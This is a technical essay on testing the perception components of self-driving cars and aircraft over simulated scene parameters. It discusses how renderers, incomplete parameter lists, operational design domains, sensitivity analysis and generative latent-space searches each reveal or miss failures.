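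Six studies are little evidence, and the counts don't show whether detectors make the same mistakes on a reconstructed scene as on the real one. The other evidence is mostly opinion. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that splats still render materials, reflections and objects that change shape poorly. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that generative methods can introduce artefacts and invented content, that they take extra computing time, and that they don't correct errors in the vehicle's dynamics.

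Reconstruction makes it much easier to collect matched pairs of real and rendered images, because nobody has to rebuild the scene by hand. A tester can withhold every tenth photograph, fit the splats to the rest, render the scene from the withheld camera positions and run the detector on both versions. But the withheld positions lie between those used for fitting, where the reconstruction should be most accurate. The scenes worth testing, such as those with an added pedestrian or a car moved into the wrong lane, have no photograph to compare with.

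The tester also loses some scene parameters. Photographs record colour and lighting together, so a basic splat scene keeps the lighting it was photographed in. S no longer includes the sun's height or the rain unless the program can separate the light from the surfaces, which is much harder. The tester can still move the camera and, within limits, the objects, though moving a parked car leaves its shadow behind and uncovers road that no photograph shows.

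With a generative model, the image may not match the requested scene parameters exactly. If the tester requests a car at 20 metres and the model generates one at 20.5 metres, a detector that correctly reports 20.5 appears to be wrong by half a metre. Such images can't be used to test a tolerance of 0.25 metres. Measuring the car's true position in the image would require a reliable perception component, which is the circular problem that scene parameters were meant to avoid. Many of these models also use random numbers, so a proof would have to hold for every s and every random input, as it did for Katz and colleagues' runway images.

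A compromise is to render the scene with an ordinary simulator and let a network change only its appearance. The parameters and labels then remain valid as long as the network doesn't move the objects. A tester can compare the outlines of objects before and after the change and discard images where they have moved. This check works well for a car on an open road, but much less well for a black seat belt on a black shirt, where the outline is hard to find in either image.

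## What the choice of parameters leaves out

Even with a perfect renderer, one that produced exactly the data a real sensor would record of the scene, tests over scene parameters could miss failures, because s covers only a few of the things that a sensor picks up. In the desert-highway example, a clean red saloon on a dry road and a muddy van with a mattress on its roof can have the same three parameter values.

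Let r stand for everything about a real scene that s doesn't name, so that the sensor records h(s, r). A renderer also has to draw something for r, and it uses whatever its developers built in. If that is a fixed value r₀, a flawless test over S establishes

> for every s in S, φ(s, f(h(s, r₀))) holds,

while safety on the road requires the same for every r that occurs there. Suppose that the component fails for 2% of the values of r, whatever s is, and that r₀ is a random pick from all of them. The test then has a 98% chance of finding no failure, whether it runs ten scenes or ten million.

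### How factors go missing

Testers leave some factors out on purpose. The TaxiNet researchers left out the tyre mark, although Fremont and colleagues list such marks among the disturbances that the network has to handle. The TaxiNet researchers' tests showed that the mark had a negligible effect, but only on the network they had at the time. A retrained network can depend on other parts of the image, so a tester who drops a parameter should check its effect again after each retraining.

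Other factors are missing because the simulator can't draw them. *CosFly* (2026) defines 15 kinds of weather for CARLA and combines them with four times of day. One of the 15, "snow haze", only raises the cloudiness and fog density. It puts no snow on the ground, so a detector tested in it never has to find a lane marking under snow. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology study, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note that CARLA's pictures stay clear at high speed, whereas pictures from real cameras blur.

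A parameter's range can also be incomplete. The TaxiNet tests ended at 6 pm. *SELMA* (2022) describes the 14 predefined conditions of CARLA 0.9.12, which combine seven kinds of weather with noon and sunset and so include no night scenes. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes in fog, covers day and night but not the hours when the sun is near the horizon. Vassilev and colleagues got several of their worst results with the sun within ten degrees of the horizon.

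Objects come from a finite set of 3D models, such as the 13 cars in Scenic's library for Grand Theft Auto V. According to *SELMA*, CARLA 0.9.12 has 24 cars, 6 trucks, 4 motorbikes, 3 bicycles and 41 pedestrians. Scenic can only place objects that somebody has defined for it, as *GzScenic* (2021) points out, so a scene can't include a horse-drawn cart until someone models one. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compares ten networks on cars of different types and colours. The average on its measure was 19.1 for a red coupé, 24.2 for a black coupé and 33.8 for a brown smart car, so a single figure for "cars" depends on which cars the library holds.

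Finally, testers often vary parameters independently even when they are correlated in the real world. Vassilev and colleagues combined every level of cloud with every level of rain. Of their first 972 scenarios, 216 had rain but no clouds, and one of these, set at night, became a case study in the paper. Such combinations use simulation time and can produce counterexamples that never occur in reality.

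Tests can also miss failures when they leave out links between parameters, such as the effect of rain on stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues tested whether networks recognise a stop sign before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour is within stopping distance of it. They used the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres in every scenario, although their own formula gives 50.72 metres for wet asphalt. A network that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain therefore passes, even though the car would not stop in time.

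### A shadow that nobody listed

Tests can include a factor that isn't in the list of parameters. The program had no parameter for shadows, but the tests still revealed TaxiNet's trouble with them because X-Plane calculated the aircraft's shadow from the time of day and the clouds, which were parameters. The runway crossing had no parameter either, but it appeared in the tests because the program varied the distance along the runway and the simulator's airport map included the crossing.

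A tester who chooses causes as parameters, such as the position of the sun, also gets the effects that the simulator calculates from them, such as shadows. A detailed simulator can therefore reveal many factors that the tester forgot, but only if its developers included them. If the flight simulator X-Plane had drawn no shadows, for example, testers would not have suspected a problem with them.

The discovery also depended on the parameter ranges, since a program limited to the morning would have missed the shadow. And someone had to look at the images, because VerifAI's table had no column for the shadow.

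Unlisted content can also spoil the labels, as the stray pedestrians in Grand Theft Auto V did. CARLA treats parked cars as part of the map, so *FogDrive*'s labeling program doesn't count them. *FogDrive* removes all parked cars from the map to ensure that every visible car has a label. As a result, it can't test a detector on a row of parked cars, where a child might step out.

### What "pedestrian" means in a simulator

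In a simulated test, "pedestrian" and the other everyday words in a specification or parameter list mean whatever the simulator draws for them.

| Word | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| "pedestrian" (CARLA 0.9.12) | draws one of 41 models |
| "vehicle" (CARLA) | places a movable object, which excludes the map's parked cars |
| "night" (*FogDrive*) | puts the sun at −90°, directly below the ground |
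| "snow haze" (*CosFly*) | raises cloudiness and fog density |
| "sun glare" (Vassilev and colleagues) | puts the sun at −10°, straight ahead |

The last row describes a condition that can't occur outdoors, because a sun ten degrees below the horizon doesn't cause glare. Elsewhere in the same study, −10° stands for night.

The 41 pedestrians differ in build, ethnicity and clothing. If none of them uses a wheelchair or carries a ladder, a proof about "every pedestrian" doesn't cover people who do. This is a limit even for ordinary appearances. Suppose that CARLA's designers had picked the 41 at random from real pedestrians, and that a detector recognises all of them in every scene. The formula for runs without failure then gives, at 95% confidence, an upper bound of

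> 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

on the share of real pedestrians whose appearance makes the detector fail. With 13 car models, the bound is 21%. Rendering the same 41 people in a million scenes doesn't lower it, because a million scenes are not a million people.

### Lists written by experts

Engineers usually begin by listing the conditions in which the system has to work, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. For driving, ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of road and weather conditions. Lists for other settings need experts in those settings. In *SCALOFT*, Proma (2025) lists conditions for a drone in an underground mine, including dust, moisture, airflow and methane. These conditions combine in thousands of ways, usually too many to simulate.

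*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes two ways to define a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to operate in. A restrictive definition includes only the conditions it names, while a permissive one includes everything it doesn't exclude. The choice determines how the definition treats conditions nobody thought of. If the engineers overlooked volcanic ash, a restrictive definition puts it outside the domain, so the system isn't supposed to operate in it. A permissive definition puts ash inside the domain, so the developers promise that the system can operate in a condition they never tested.

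The restrictive version is more cautious, but it only helps if the vehicle detects that it has left its domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle without a detector for smoke, which would keep driving through smoke even if its developers had listed it as a condition to avoid. Nobody will have built a detector for a condition that is on no list.

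Aviation regulators ask for more than a list. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants evidence that tests cover the whole domain without gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for this:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
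2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, either by physical law or only statistically.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or can't be dangerous.
4. Divide each remaining range into bins, with smaller bins where safety depends on them more.
5. Check that at least one executed test lies in every combination of bins, and run new tests for the empty ones.

Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The third step and related steps cut the number of combinations by about 60%. The second step would have caught the case of rain without clouds. The researchers also warn that merging parameters can hide differences that matter for safety, and that one test in a bin doesn't guarantee correct behaviour in the rest of it.

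The procedure finds empty bins, but a parameter that nobody listed has no bins. To look for missing parameters, a company could have two teams list hazards separately. If one team names 30 hazards, the other names 25, and 20 appear on both lists, a common estimate of the total is 30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5. Together the teams have found 35, so two or three are probably missing. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. Engineers with the same training tend to think of the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

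### Measuring which parameters matter

Sensitivity analysis varies many factors in the simulator and measures how much each one changes the result. Vassilev and colleagues ran five object detectors on the approach to the stop sign and averaged their probabilities for "stop sign". The average had to reach 0.75 before the stopping distance. The first set of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4) combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects among the weather parameters. Obstruction mattered even in clear weather. With an ambulance partly covering the sign, the average was near zero at the stopping distance and rose above 0.75 only within 13.55 metres.

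The second set, with 1,056 scenarios, used the full range of CARLA's weather settings and added obstacles such as trees, poles and graffiti. In one clear-sky scenario, the sign's colour, texture and contrast had changed, and the average probability rose and fell as the car approached.

The ranking only includes factors that the researchers varied. They write that the number of combinations kept them from testing more. Adding ten factors with three levels each would increase the number of scenarios from 972 to 57 million, which would take 55 years to simulate at 30 seconds each. They suggest random sampling or a guided search, which would remove the need to test every combination. But someone would still have to choose which factors to vary. Sensitivity analysis is therefore a good way to remove a parameter from a list, as with the tyre mark, but it is a poor way to discover parameters that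 the list lacks.

### Learning from real failures

Real data include the factors that s leaves out. A tester can take a failure from a real drive, fill in s as fully as possible, render that scene and run the component again. If the component now passes, either the renderer drew something badly or s lacks a parameter. The tester can then add candidate parameters, such as road wetness or jacket reflectivity, until the failure returns.

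Real data can reveal a missing parameter even before anyone has an explanation. Suppose that a tester photographs the same arrangement on 20 different days, with the same values for all listed parameters, and the detector finds the pedestrian 14 times. Something that isn't in s must have decided the other six. In general, the variation in a component's results has two parts:

> total variance = variance between scenes s + average variance within the same s.

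If a renderer always draws the same picture for the same s, the second part is zero in simulation, so running more simulations cannot reveal its size on real photographs. There, it measures how much s leaves out. It also includes camera noise, which the tester can estimate from photographs taken seconds apart.

Engineers can also use collected failures to estimate how likely the next failure is to have a cause they haven't seen before. If they trace 200 real failures to their causes, and 12 of the causes occur only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is roughly 12/200, or 6%. This rule, the Good–Turing estimate, assumes that the failures are independent and that the next one comes from the same conditions. It also covers only failures that someone noticed. If a car overlooks a pedestrian on the far pavement and drives on, engineers won't find the failure unless a person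 labels the recording.

Real failures also arrive late, as in ANYbotics' field tests of software that was already released.

### Letting a network supply the dimensions

A generative network learns from photographs how images vary, so a tester can search its internal numbers, the latent space, without writing a list. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a generative adversarial network that draws an object of a requested class. The request supplies the label. They then added small changes to the output of the generator's first six layers, which mostly control properties such as shape and position:

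> new output of layer i = old output of layer i + pᵢ.

A gradient search adjusted the changes p until the tested classifier gave a particular wrong answer. A limit on the total size of p was meant to keep the object recognisable. In an earlier experiment, people judged that about 80% of such images still showed the original class. Up to one in five "failures" may therefore come from a wrong label, which isn't a problem with rendered scenes.

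To test whether the method finds faults, Dunn and colleagues trained eight networks with deliberate biases. One learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under clouds. The search had no parameter for clouds, yet in about 70% of its failing images the sky had visibly changed in the expected direction. Results for the other networks varied. For a network that separated oranges from lemons by the presence of leaves, the bias was visible in 69% of the tests that started from an orange and 11% of those that started from a lemon. Dunn and colleagues suspect this is because the generator rarely draws lemons with leaves. The training photographs limit which images a latent space can produce, much as the model library limits a simulator.

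Dunn and colleagues then tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate image classifiers at the time. The search found at least 200 failures for every pair of classes, but people looking at the images couldn't say what had caused the failures. Dunn and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because a classifier need not rely on features that people have words for. The texture of a lion's fur, for example, may be more useful for recognising it than its legs, which are often hidden. They conclude that testing only features with names is "good, but not enough".

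The faults also differed from those that pixel attacks find. Two networks trained to withstand pixel attacks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-attack images for EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% of the generator's images.

A latent space covers variations that no expert would list, but this also makes it hard to use in a safety argument. An airport can check whether its rain exceeds a limit, but not whether a foggy morning lies within a distance ε in a generator's sixth layer. A latent search is more useful for auditing a list of parameters. If a tester fixes all the named parameters, varies the rest with a generator and finds failures, then either the list is missing something or the generator has produced something unnatural. A person can look at the images to decide which.

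Mozumder and colleagues combine listed values with an open search. Their experts write a tree of features that can contain a blank, for example "type: truck, bus, sedan, _", which is how the unlisted colour teal could turn up. For each feature, the image-editing model makes ten edits to each of 100 images.

An experiment with Mars images shows how much a general instruction can miss. A network had to mark big rocks in pictures from NASA's rovers. When an editing model was told only to change the weather, a thousand edits produced no image that caused a failure. When it was told to add a dust storm, some images did cause failures. The dust storm came from the experts' tree of conditions, and none of the available pictures showed one.

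### Whether a list can ever be complete

Supporters of explicit lists don't usually claim that their lists are complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it "evidently ambitious" to cover all essential scenarios, and adds that ordinary software testing faces the same difficulty and has developed methods for it. Dreossi and colleagues likewise argued only that changes in the scene should have priority. The main argument for a list is that others can check it. Anyone who reads the TaxiNet program can see that it leaves out night and drizzle, and can object to the omission. A test set of a million road photographs also has gaps, but nobody can find them just by looking through the photographs.

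The opposing view is that improving the list of parameters can't establish how much it still leaves out. The nameless features that Dunn and colleagues describe are the best evidence for this, because a longer list of named parameters would not include them. Mozumder and colleagues make a related complaint that simulators' parameters limit how much real variation a test can explore.

How much the omitted conditions matter depends on the setting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the conditions for driving as "relatively statable in advance", since they consist largely of weather, road types and speeds. Battlefield conditions are harder to list because opponents contest them and can look for whatever is missing from a published list. Even so, the paper suggests testing military systems on samples from a space of conditions that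 the developers declare, and claiming coverage only of that space.

The two sides mostly disagree about what a list of parameters is for. An incomplete list is still useful as a statement of assumptions, but even a long one can't show that nothing else can go wrong. The regulator's demand for a domain without gaps can only refer to gaps between listed parameters. For roads and runways, the list seems worth writing, provided that the team keeps testing in the real world for causes of failure that aren't on it.

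The first side's argument has a weak point in practice, though, because a Scenic program shows only the parameters that the tester chose. The 41 pedestrians, the dry road under the rain and the missing parked cars come from the simulator's libraries and default settings, and others can check these assumptions only if the team publishes them too. *FogDrive*'s developers did this in an appendix for the parked cars and the position of the sun at night.
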